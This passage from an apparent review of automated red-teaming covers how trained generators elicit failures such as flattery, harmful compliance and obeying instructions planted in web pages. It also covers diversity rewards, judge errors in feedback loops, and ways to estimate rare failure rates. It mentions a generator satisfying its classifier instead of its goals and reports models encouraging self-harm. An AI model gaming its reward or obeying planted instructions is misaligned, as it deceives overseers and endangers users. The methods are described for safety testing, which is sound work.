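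The main test used GPT-4 Turbo as the target and a generator about the size of GPT-3.5, with 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. OpenAI's moderation classifier determined which answers counted as failures. Each method had three training runs, and the table averages over ten attempts per goal.

| Method | Failure rate | Mean embedding distance | Distance with the subject removed |
|---|---|---|---|
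| No training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reward | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% (± 42) | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals with rules and examples, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, subject removed in the reward | 79% (± 13) | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The goals and the repeated attempts each made the prompts more varied but modestly reduced the number of failures found. The spread of ±42 points for the curiosity reward suggests that one of its three runs went badly, so the table is a weak basis for ranking it. But when the researchers read the curiosity reward's prompts, they found them fairly uniform, despite the distances in the table.

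The result is weaker than it looks because the generator mostly ignored the goals. In this test, $R_{\text{success}}$ averaged the score from the goal's own rule with the score from the moderation classifier, and the generator learned to satisfy the classifier. By the goals' own rules, the success rate was 15% with one attempt and only 3% with repeated attempts. The variety came more from the example and difference terms than from the long list of things to test. Similarly, a generator in a flattery loop might be asked for prompts that elicit overpraise of business plans, tax returns and poems, and return many differently worded prompts that elicit some kind of flattery, but not necessarily the kind requested.

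A second test supports that explanation. The generator planted irrelevant instructions in material that the target reads, such as a web page. No general classifier could judge whether the target had wrongly obeyed them, so the only success score was the goal's own rule, and the generator had to pursue the goals. Prompts succeeded 2% of the time without training, 32% after one-attempt training and 42% after training with repeated attempts. The mean embedding distance was between 0.20 and 0.23 in all three cases.

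### Penalising what earlier rounds found

Multiple attempts at one goal keep a generator from repeating itself on that goal. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) applies the same principle to whole training runs. Its generator, called an investigator, receives a description of a behaviour or an exact answer $y$ and writes a prompt meant to produce it.

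The investigator first learns to predict ordinary prompts from the target's answers to them. Then, in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it writes several prompts, and training favours whichever makes the target more likely to give the wanted answer. DPO makes the prompts effective but tends to make them less varied. In some runs where the wanted answer was a passage of ordinary web text, the investigator mostly learned to put the passage in the prompt and ask the target to repeat it.

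The team therefore trains a new investigator in each round, with a reward that penalises the prompts earlier investigators would write:

$$r_i(x)=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\bar p_{i-1}(x\mid y)$$

Here $p_m(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives the wanted answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\bar p_{i-1}(x\mid y)$ is the average probability of prompt $x$ across all the earlier investigators. Past prompts don't need to be stored, because the earlier investigators can be used to compute how likely they were to write any given prompt.

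For example, in the earlier two-kinds model, the poem prompt draws flattery 40% of the time and the tax return prompt 30%. The first investigator writes the poem prompt 99% of the time. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value in one of the team's experiments, the second investigator's reward is $\ln 0.4-0.5\ln 0.99\approx-0.91$ for the poem prompt and $\ln 0.3-0.5\ln 0.01\approx1.10$ for the tax return prompt. The second investigator therefore learns to write about tax returns, and an equal mixture of the two investigators covers both kinds.

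This penalty can be derived from a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for maximising a complicated function over a set of possible mixtures. At each step, the method replaces the function with a straight-line approximation at the current mixture, finds the single answer that maximises the approximation, and moves the mixture part of the way towards it. Li and colleagues want a mixture of prompts with a high success score and high entropy. The slope of the entropy at prompt $x$ is $-(\log \bar p(x)+1)$, which is large for prompts the mixture rarely produces. Using this slope in the approximation gives the reward $r_i$, apart from a constant. The mixture can therefore spread even when each investigator is narrow, as trained generators tend to be.

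The mathematics also gives the point where the spreading stops. The mixture is in balance when no prompt is worth more than any other that it uses, which happens when

$$\bar p(x)\propto p_m(y\mid x)^{1/\lambda}$$

if one leaves out the term that keeps prompts fluent. With $\lambda=0.5$, the shares in the flattery example are proportional to $0.4^2$ and $0.3^2$, so poems settle at 64%. In the earlier loop, which simply followed its successes, poems never stopped gaining. A tester who wants more even coverage can raise $\lambda$.

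Each investigator had 25 tries at each of 50 requests that the target, Llama 3.1 8B, should refuse. The results of the rounds largely matched this account's predictions.

| Investigator | Requests with a success | Entropy of its prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 42% | 0.33 |
| Round 1 (DPO only) | 98% | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 88% | 0.29 |
| Round 3 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Round 4 | 86% | 0.55 |
| Mixture of all four | 98% | 2.08 |

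Each investigator produced a narrow range of tests, but the mixture of investigators produced a much wider one. The later investigators were somewhat less effective because they could not reuse the first one's best strategies.

The benefit was smaller on another task, where the investigators tried to make the target endorse common misconceptions. With 25 tries per misconception, the first round succeeded on 83.7% of the misconceptions and the mixture on 85.2%. Pooling three rounds, with 75 tries in all, raised the success rate to 93%, though some of the increase would come from the extra tries. The team reports that gains were limited after the first few rounds.

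The penalty can also fail if an earlier investigator's prompts are too narrow. Some investigators varied their prompts so little that they were useless for steering the next round, presumably because they assigned a low probability to even slight rewordings, which therefore escaped the penalty. The team instead based the penalty on an early checkpoint of each investigator, which used much the same approach with more variation.

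### What the variety terms cost

Each added term needs a weight, and the right weight depends on the target. Hong and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, since a novelty reward with too much weight dominates training. The experiments in *DiveR-CT* show how sensitive the balance is. When Zhao and colleagues used their nearest-neighbour novelty in the curiosity reward and left the weight on the score at 0.4, the failure rate dropped from 69% to 48%. On two Llama chat models that were harder to provoke, failures fell dramatically under the curiosity reward's original weights, because novelty was easier to achieve than success. An adjustable weight avoids that, but somebody still has to set the threshold. If the target fails too rarely for any generator to reach the threshold, the weight on success will rise to its upper limit and the variety terms will have little effect.

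The generator may also earn novelty rewards for prompts that are useless to the tester. Hong's and Zhao's rewards both include terms for readability, but the examples of both methods in *DiveR-CT* are full of invented compound words and absurd details that no real user would type. Beutel and colleagues found that their generator could raise its difference score by adding arbitrary text, so their reward penalises length.

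Zhao and colleagues also compared the generated prompts with unsafe questions from an existing safety dataset, using a word-overlap score where higher means more alike. Prompts from DiveR-CT scored 0.05 to 0.07, those from the curiosity reward about 0.04, and those from an untrained generator 0.17. The untrained generator almost never made the target fail, so it can't replace a trained one. But the comparison suggests that training for success and novelty together moves the tests away from the way people write.

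A subtler version of this problem is rewording the same approach, which Bullwinkel and colleagues saw with their entropy bonus. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in two recent methods that reward unpredictable wording or distance between texts, and tested how well the target held up after training on the results. The first method made the target fail 69% of the time during the search, against 33% for the second. Yet the target trained on the first method's successful prompts was less robust, failing on 47.5% of the strongest unseen tests against 27.5%. The first method's extra successes were largely repeats, and training on them helped the target little. He, Wang and colleagues instead break successful prompts down into reusable components and reward the generator when a success contains something the known components can't account for.

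Adding a reward for variety can also ruin the training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B to write tests for a list of behaviours, then tried it on behaviours it had not seen in training. The model with the best validation score made targets fail 29% of the time on the unseen behaviours, compared with 21% for the untrained generator, but its successful prompts were slightly less varied. The team then added a term that rewards distance from a fixed set of prompts written by the untrained generator.

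In one configuration, the variety term slightly lowered the target's failure rate on the training behaviours, raised it on unseen ones, and made the successful prompts more varied than the untrained generator's. The gain on unseen behaviours is the most useful of these results, because testers care about behaviours that nobody thought to train on. When the team added the same term to their best configuration, training collapsed and the generator could hardly make the target fail, even on the training behaviours. The team can't explain the collapse. They weighted success and variety equally in every run and lacked the computing power to try other weights.

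Part of the problem may be that the variety term compares each prompt with a reference set that never changes. A generator that finds one kind of prompt far from the set can keep producing it and collect the full reward, much like the repeated tax return prompt. This may help explain why the researchers couldn't identify anything new when they read the prompts from training with the variety term.

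## What happens when the scorer is wrong?

A feedback loop steers the generator toward prompts that cause scorer mistakes as readily as toward prompts that cause mistakes by the target model. A scorer that is right about 98% of ordinary answers can therefore be wrong about most of the answers the loop collects.

Rare failures cause trouble even without feedback. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are real failures, $s$ the share of those that the scorer catches, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of good answers that it flags (marks as failures). The share of flagged answers that are real failures, called the scorer's precision, is

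$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose the target flatters the user in 10 of 1,000 answers. The scorer catches all 10 but also flags 18 of the other 990, a false positive rate of 1.8%. Its precision is 10/28, or 36%, so most of the answers it flags don't flatter the user.

A loop makes this worse if the mistakes cluster. Suppose all 18 false alarms come from 20 prompts in which the user shares good work and the target's praise is deserved. The ten real failures come from 20 prompts in which a nervous user shares weak work. The other 960 prompts produce neither. If the loop fills each round in proportion to the last round's successes, as in the earlier two-kinds model, the next rounds look like this:

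| Round | Prompts with nervous users | Prompts with good work | Real failures | False alarms | Answers scored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 357 | 643 | 179 | 579 | 58% |
| 3 | 236 | 764 | 118 | 688 | 69% |

The scorer is the same in all three rounds. The good-work prompts come to dominate because the scorer flags 90% of them, while the real weakness appears in only half of the tests on nervous users.

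### Evidence from people who checked the flagged answers

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) reports the first problem in a test without a feedback loop. The study tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 keep refusing harmful requests after small changes of wording. A program made 1,836 rewrites of 97 requests without using either model's answers. Three classifiers voted on each answer and flagged 312 as cases where a model complied after refusing the original request. Three researchers checked all 312 and confirmed 19, or 6%, but left a few dozen undecided, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

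Many of the rewrites had changed what the request asked for, so complying with them was not a failure. In a sample of 150 rewrites, 89% kept the original intent, but only 28% of the rewrites that led to flagged answers did. Checking a random sample of prompts is therefore a poor way to judge whether the prompts that seem to succeed are valid. Repeating the tests doesn't help much either. When the team ran the 312 prompts four more times, the classifiers flagged about 80% of the new answers.

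The classifiers flagged 17% of the answers to rewrites that swapped one group of people for another, and 8% of the answers to paraphrases. A feedback loop based on these flags would have mistakenly generated more swaps, since people confirmed only 3 of 591 swaps and 8 of 1,143 paraphrases.

The evidence from searches that do use scores points the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied five methods of provoking harmful replies, two of which use a judge's scores to pick or improve their results. People labelled 6,642 answers from four open models, all of which one judge model had already flagged. They rated 1,437 of them as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

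The researchers then ran four other judges on a balanced sample of these answers, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates how accurate judges are in general, because every answer in the sample had already triggered the first judge. But it is close to the relevant figure for a loop, because a loop learns from flagged answers.

One of the five methods tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of the five, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat while the methods ran, so long searches didn't clearly make the answers worse.

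Adding judges helps less than one might hope, because judges make some of the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that the other three judges all got wrong, whereas it would have stayed at about half if their errors were independent. The team recommends collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour before counting a failure. If 22% of flagged answers are real failures and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is real. If the errors aren't independent, all five may come from the same scoring mistake.

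Zhang and colleagues examined how a scorer's preferences affect a loop by using seven models in turn as the scorer, with Kimi K2.6 as the target. On a fixed set of prompts, failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the scorer. In a loop with GPT-5.5 as the generator, they ranged from 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the scorer to 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

That spread may have arisen because the scorers steered their loops in different directions, or because the loops produced more borderline answers, on which scorers disagree anyway. In a separate run that used Kimi for all three roles, six other models regraded all 282 answers and agreed with 98.9% of the pass/fail marks, which favours the steering explanation. But nobody regraded the GPT-5.5 loops, where the spread was widest, and each pairing had only one run. Across all 49 pairings, the choice of scorer by itself explained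 5.6% of the variation in failure rates, compared with 73.9% for the choice of generator and 20.5% for the particular combination.

### Checking the scorer before the loop starts

A tester can compare a judge model with people before relying on it. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and the people rank the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the people, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The team thinks these two did best partly because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

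A judge can rank transcripts in nearly the right order and still miscount failures. If it scored every transcript two points too high, the order would stay almost the same. But Bloom counts scores of 7 or more as failures, so every transcript that deserved a 5 or 6 would become a failure. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most on low and high scores. Still, 40 transcripts over 12 behaviours is only about three each, too few to reveal a gap in the rubric for any one behaviour.

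The team also scored each of 50 transcripts five times to see whether the judges were consistent. The Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost always gave a transcript the same score each time. GPT-5's scores varied widely, and they varied more without extended reasoning and on transcripts with higher average scores.

Noise like this is more harmful in a loop, because the loop keeps the high scores. If a judge gives a borderline answer a 7 one time in five, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten such answers will get a 7 and become a "failure" for the generator to copy.

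Averaging several scorings of the same answer reduces the noise. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed number of scorings among answers. Its rule gives the next scoring to the answer with the highest $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answer's scores and $n$ is the number of scorings so far. For example, if three answers have variances of 0.25, 1 and 4, the rule divides 21 scorings into 1, 4 and 16. When the variances are unknown, the method estimates them as it goes. It needed about half as many scorings as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error. The method assumes that a judge's errors cancel out over many scorings, so it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

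### WeirdChat

To catch that kind of mistake, people have to look at the answers the search finds. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) did this in *WeirdChat* for a public catalogue of unexpected behaviour that the research organisation Transluce released in July 2026. The catalogue holds more than 175,000 annotated transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemma 4 31B. The team grouped the transcripts into over 1,300 patterns, each of which a single user prompt can bring out.

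Some of the patterns are fairly harmless, such as making up a name for the user or answering an English question in Russian. Others are dangerous. In one transcript, a user wants a way to mark a friendship and the model describes a ritual of serious self-injury. In another, a model tells a seriously ill user that dying would relieve the family, then gives a crisis line number in the same reply.

The team searched for prompts in two ways. A white-box search, which has access to the target's internals, evolved prompts towards a chosen behaviour. A black-box search, which needs only the target's replies, generated and tested many prompts.

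The scorer, Gemma 4 31B, answered a rubric of yes/no questions to reach a verdict. Such questions suit replies like the one with the crisis line, because a question like "Does any part of the reply encourage suicide?" has a clear answer. A judge asked for an overall impression might let the helpful half offset the harmful half.

The draft rubrics had gaps, and the first one for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit such gaps, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit. The calculation above explains why. If a target almost never recommends self-injury but readily mentions ice, nearly all the successes will come from prompts that lead it to mention ice.

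The team corrected the rubrics in rounds. In each round, a person read transcripts that the search had found under the draft rubric and labelled whether each one showed the behaviour. Where the judge's label differed from the person's, a language model agent revised the rubric to match the person's label. The rounds continued until the judge's labels consistently matched the person's.

This puts human effort where the search has pushed the scorer hardest, which a check on ordinary transcripts can't do. But people see mainly what the draft rubric let through, so a rubric that is too narrow gets little correction. The rubric was also rewritten to match the labels, so its agreement with them is bound to be high, and a fair test needs fresh transcripts. Finally, Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and one of the six targets, so it may have missed some of its own faults.

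The team then sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, and the rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. Resampling filters out results that were due to chance, but a rubric error would recur in every new sample scored by the same judge.

### GrowLoop

WeirdChat's searches exposed faults in the rubrics. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba's mapping company Amap in which the rubric and the test conversations are each used to revise the other. The system evaluates how human-like a chatbot's replies are, which people recognise easily but struggle to define.

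The system starts from 50 conversations, each with replies from four models. Three experts rated every reply as 0 (fatal), 1 (poor) or 2 (good), and the team kept only conversations where the experts agreed on all four replies. An agent drafts two rubrics from these ratings, one for disqualifying faults and one for quality. A judge model applies them, and the agent looks for the cause of each disagreement between the judge and the experts, edits the rubric and repeats the process. The judge's agreement with the experts rose from 65.4% to 86.6% over ten rounds on the quality rubric, and reached 91.5% in six rounds on the rubric for disqualifying faults.

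In one seed conversation, the user repeatedly makes clear that they don't want to talk, and a model replies that it will stop and keep them company quietly. The experts rated this reply 1, but the judge rated it 2. The agent traced the error to a criterion that rewarded anything relevant to the topic, and rewrote it so that the judge would consider what the user had requested. The new wording also corrected the score on a similar conversation that the agent hadn't used.

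An agent could easily patch the rubric with a special rule for each disagreement. GrowLoop guards against this by setting aside the conversation that prompted an edit and keeping the edit only if it resolves other disagreements of the same type. It also limits the rubric's length, so new text has to replace old text.

In the other half of the loop, the rubric guides agents that write new test conversations. If the target models' replies show a recurring fault that no criterion covers, people label new examples and the rubric revision starts again. The system accepts a set of 500 conversations only if it passes five checks. One check requires the scores to rank four models in the order the team fixed in advance from public benchmarks. This protects against meaningless tests, but a conversation on which the strongest model does worst counts against the set, even if it reveals a real weakness.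 A tester looking for unexpected failures would do better to drop that check.

Lin and colleagues tested the rubric on 178 of the generated conversations, using 355 pairs of replies that the experts had rated unanimously. The judge matched the experts' verdict on 78% of the pairs, with ties counted as a possible verdict, compared with 58% for the best of nine other methods. On pairs with a clear winner, the judge scored only 87% to the other method's 85%, so most of the gain came from recognising when two replies were equally good. The comparison leaves out almost half of the replies because the experts disagreed about them. The team has tested only one full turn of the outer loop, so it is unknown whether the rubric would keep improving or start to drift.

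### Failures that the scorer misses

When the scorer flags a good answer as a failure, the flag leaves a record that someone can check. But if it misses a real failure, it scores the answer as good, and the generator moves away from the prompts that led to it.

Suppose the target flatters 40% of users who share a tax return and 20% of users who share a poem. The scorer recognises only one in eight of the flattering replies about tax returns, but all of those about poems. After 20 tests on each topic, the loop has recorded one failure on tax returns and four on poems.

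If the loop picks topics by Thompson sampling, as Zhang and colleagues do, it draws a failure rate for each topic from a Beta distribution with parameters $f+1$ and $n-f+1$, where $f$ is now the number of recorded failures in $n$ tests, and tests the topic with the highest draw. The draws average 9% for tax returns and 23% for poems. The loop will therefore choose poems next about 91% of the time, although the target flatters twice as often on tax returns. More tests would not correct this, because the scorer would keep missing the same replies.

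*AdversaBench* (2026) points out that a lenient judge misses real failures, a strict one reports false ones, and a tester with a single judge can't detect either error. Its method uses three judges and another model to break ties. It also warns that frequent agreement between judges can be uninformative. Two judges that each flag a random 95% of answers will agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero.

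Most human checks cover only the answers that the scorer flagged, because finding a few missed failures would mean reading thousands of good answers. Moshood's team and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both took this approach. *ARES* (2026), which describes a loop for finding and repairing unsafe behaviour, provides some evidence about unflagged answers. Three security researchers checked 100 sampled answers and agreed with the judge on every one it had scored as a refusal. A second judge model agreed with 98% of the safe labels and 97% of the unsafe ones. These results are reassuring about explicit refusals, which are easy to recognise, but subtler failures are harder to detect, as the lenient scorer in Automated Capability Discovery showed.

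People can estimate how many failures a scorer misses by reading a random sample of the answers it passed. If the scorer passed 950 answers and a reader finds 2 failures in a sample of 100, the scorer has probably missed about 19 in all. Even if the reader found none, it could have missed up to about 28. The sample should include topics that the loop has dropped. In the example above, reading the 19 unflagged answers about tax returns would reveal seven missed failures and return the loop to that topic.

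### Comparing scores after the rubric changes

Correcting a rubric during a loop makes failure rates from different rounds hard to compare. If the rubric counts deserved praise as flattery in round 1 but not in round 5, the failure rate can drop from 30% to 20% even though the target model hasn't changed. The tester can't tell whether the later prompts were worse at finding failures or the corrected rubric was better at rejecting false ones.

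A tester can respond to this objection by freezing the final rubric and rescoring every stored answer with it, which needs only more calls to the scorer. This resolves the objection only for the scores, and only if the tester also freezes the judge model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared Mistral Small 3.1 with its upgrade, 3.2, as judges of the same research proposals. After the upgrade, 59% of the proposals in the old judge's top 30% were no longer in the top 30%, and the new judge gave the same score to 93% of all the proposals.

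Judge updates don't always move scores in the same direction either. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), essay scores rose by 45 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the judge, then fell by 133 when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. The fall was about two thirds of a step on each of the rubric's five criteria.

If the old judge is no longer available, the tester can compare ranks instead of raw scores. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same research papers. When each version selected the top 30% by its own percentiles, the two agreed on an average of 46.5 papers out of 56. With raw ratings they agreed on 32, about what chance would produce. But ranks can't show whether the failure rate has changed, because every set of answers has a worst 30%, however good the answers are.

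Rescoring can change an evaluation's conclusions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) regraded stored runs of $\tau^2$-bench, a test of AI agents in customer service. Revised criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and reversed the order of two models. This is a reason to publish results under both versions of the criteria, so that readers can see which comparisons depend on the wording.

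The reply is weakest on the choice of tests, because rescoring can't change which prompts the loop wrote. In the table at the start of this section, a corrected scorer would remove the 688 false alarms from round 3. But 764 of that round's 1,000 prompts would still be about good work, because the loop chose its topics using the old scorer's scores. If the loop dropped a topic because the old scorer missed failures there, there would be few answers on that topic to rescore. After a large correction, the tester needs to run the search again, or at least return to the dropped topics.

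A fixed set of anchor answers can show how large a correction was, though Lin and colleagues leave this step to future work. The tester might have people label 200 answers once, some flagged and some not, then score them with each version of the rubric. If two versions agree on 198, the rounds are roughly comparable. If they agree on only 160, the tester should rescore the archive and probably search again. The agent that revises the rubric must never see the anchor labels, or it will fit the rubric to those 200 answers and the corrections will look better than they are.

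## What can the results say about how often a model fails?

Suppose a loop runs 100 tests for flattery. In 80 of them, a nervous user shares a poem, and the target flatters half of these users. The other 20 tests cover everything else people ask about, and the target flatters nobody. The raw failure rate is 40%. But if nervous users sharing poems make up only 1% of real conversations, the estimated failure rate in real use is $0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0$, or 0.5%.

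That estimate is also uncertain. A target that flattered 14% of the other users would still pass all 20 tests about one time in 20, so the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate for those users is about 14%. The rate in use could be nearly 30 times the estimate, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the conversations the loop hardly tested. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% in those conversations would take about 600 tests without a failure.

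The figure of one half for nervous poets is also suspect, because the loop kept writing prompts like the ones that had already worked. Its 80 poems are therefore not a fair sample of what nervous poets send. Using the same results to find a weakness and to measure it is a form of circular analysis. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute took explicit measures against it in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They registered their study in advance and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models to measure how 12 features of a scenario change the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. For a loop, it is simpler to retest with fresh prompts, which is also the safeguard against chance findings.

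### Reweighting the tests

The step from 40% to 0.5% is a simple case of importance weighting:

$$\hat S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

Here $p$ is the reference distribution, as before, $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the loop would choose prompt $x_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure. In the example, each test on a nervous poet gets a weight of $0.01/0.8=0.0125$ and each of the others gets $0.99/0.2=4.95$. One failure among the other 20 tests, whether real or a false alarm by the scorer, would raise the estimate from 0.5% to almost 5.5%.

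The weights still work when $q$ changes from round to round, as long as the program records $q$ for each test. Without $q$, testers have to reweight whole categories, as above. To do that, they need to know each category's share of real use and have typical prompts from each category.

The loop must also be able to reach every kind of failure. If it never tests some of them, the estimate is too low, and *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) points out that more samples from the same source can't remove this bias. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues explain in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) that even when the search can reach every kind of failure, the estimate can have infinite variance if it visits some failures far too rarely. A tester can guard against this by drawing a fixed share of every round directly from the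 reference distribution. If that share is a fifth, no weight can exceed 5.

Even with known weights, reweighting can be no more accurate than random sampling on a small budget. In the ProEval experiments, Huang and colleagues tried four methods that predict which questions are informative, test the model on those, and reweight the results. With a budget of 1% of each benchmark, these methods had a lower average error than random sampling in only 13 of 36 comparisons.

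Reweighting also needs at least one failure, since the estimate is otherwise zero. *Low probability estimation in language models* proposes a method that needs no failing prompt. It fits a distribution to the target's internal activations and uses it to estimate how likely the failure is, so it requires access to the target's internals.

### The propensity bound

Some failures occur only occasionally, even when the target gets the same prompt each time. If it gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, 100 samples will almost certainly contain none, and the tester can't tell whether a change to the prompt made the failure more likely. In 2025 the organisation Transluce proposed the propensity bound for this problem. 3Blue1Brown's profile of the organisation, *Transluce*, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's answers satisfy criteria written in ordinary language.

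A second model, the proposal model, writes answers that show the behaviour, and the program works out how likely the target would be to give them. For a prompt $x$, the bound can be written as

$$\log \mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\big[s(y)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{y\sim q(y\mid x)}\big[\log s(y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $s(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ from 0 to 1, $p$ is the target's probability of giving that answer and $q$ is the proposal model's. The judge's score raises the bound, and the difference between the two log-probabilities lowers it when the target would be unlikely to write such an answer. The inequality holds for any proposal model, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

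Suppose the target flatters a poet in one answer in 1,000, choosing equally often among ten flattering replies. A proposal model that also writes all ten equally often gives a lower bound of exactly one in 1,000. One that always writes the same reply gives one in 10,000, which is still a valid lower bound but ten times too low. With pass/fail scores and a proposal that only writes replies showing the behaviour, the gap between the bound and the true rate on a log scale is the reverse KL divergence that PosteriorBench measures. Fine-tuning reached a value of 4.3 on one of that benchmark's tasks, which would make the bound about 74 times too low. A low bound is therefore little evidence that a model is safe, although a high one is strong evidence of a weakness if the judge is right.

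In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), Transluce researcher Schwettmann presents the bound mainly as a way to give a generator a smoother reward when successes are too rare to learn from. Transluce used it on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and its generators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The bound doesn't always give enough guidance, though. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) tried it on behaviours that had never appeared in thousands of earlier attempts, and it led to almost no successes.

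The bound applies only to that prompt, so it can't show how often real users send anything similar. Schwettmann makes this point about Transluce's searches in general, and the same is true of WeirdChat's resampled rates, which range from 1% to nearly 100%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the small sample to forecast failures in a larger one. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer was fine. As the number of prompts grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way:

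$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

$Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. The method fits $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values in the sample and extends the curve. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. It falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in $n$. At 10,000 prompts it is 6.1, so the worst prompt should fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 should fail about 1.7% of the time.

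Many small risks also add up. If 10,000 users each send a prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. Overestimates are safer than underestimates when deciding whether to release a model, and the method's estimates were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

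Those tests mostly used the probability of one exact harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a more realistic test, the team repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would make the model fail more than half the time.

Like the Good-Turing estimate, the method assumes that all the prompts come from the same distribution. In a loop, the worst prompt found so far gets worse partly because more prompts have been tried and partly because the generator is learning, and the fitted curve doesn't distinguish these causes. The remedy is again to draw a fresh sample from a frozen generator, though real users may still behave differently. Jones and colleagues did not test the method under such shifts in distribution, and their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as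 many prompts as the sample, far fewer than a large deployment would receive.

Forecasts can still help evaluators allocate a loop's budget. The team used forecasts to predict whether many prompts from a cheap generator or fewer from an expensive one would find the worse failure. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was correct more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

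*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* instead extrapolates from models that fail more often. It blends the target model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, measures the failure rate in blends where failures are common, and extends the trend back to the target. The logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly linearly with the blending weight. The tester needs the model's parameters to make the blends.

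### A search that keeps track of probability

A loop can also be designed so that its results can be converted into a failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program called RareTrap. Its generator is a fixed recipe that turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, rather than a language model that writes freely. The recipe defines the reference distribution exactly, so the program can move towards worse answers while still tracking how unusual they are.

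The team studied runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. In a test of the model OLMo 3 7B, the program first sampled 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 479 tokens. Starting from the prompts that produced them, the program generated more prompts whose answers also reached 479 tokens, and the longest tenth of these answers had at least 992. It repeated the process with 992 as the threshold, and 38.5% of the next set of answers reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer that long is $0.1\times0.1\times0.385$, or about 0.4%, and the run used 2,800 answers.

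In four settings where failures were common enough to count directly, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary random sampling. This is good evidence that the method is accurate at those failure rates, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim it is accurate for much rarer events. Through an API, the method produced estimates of two or three failures in 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

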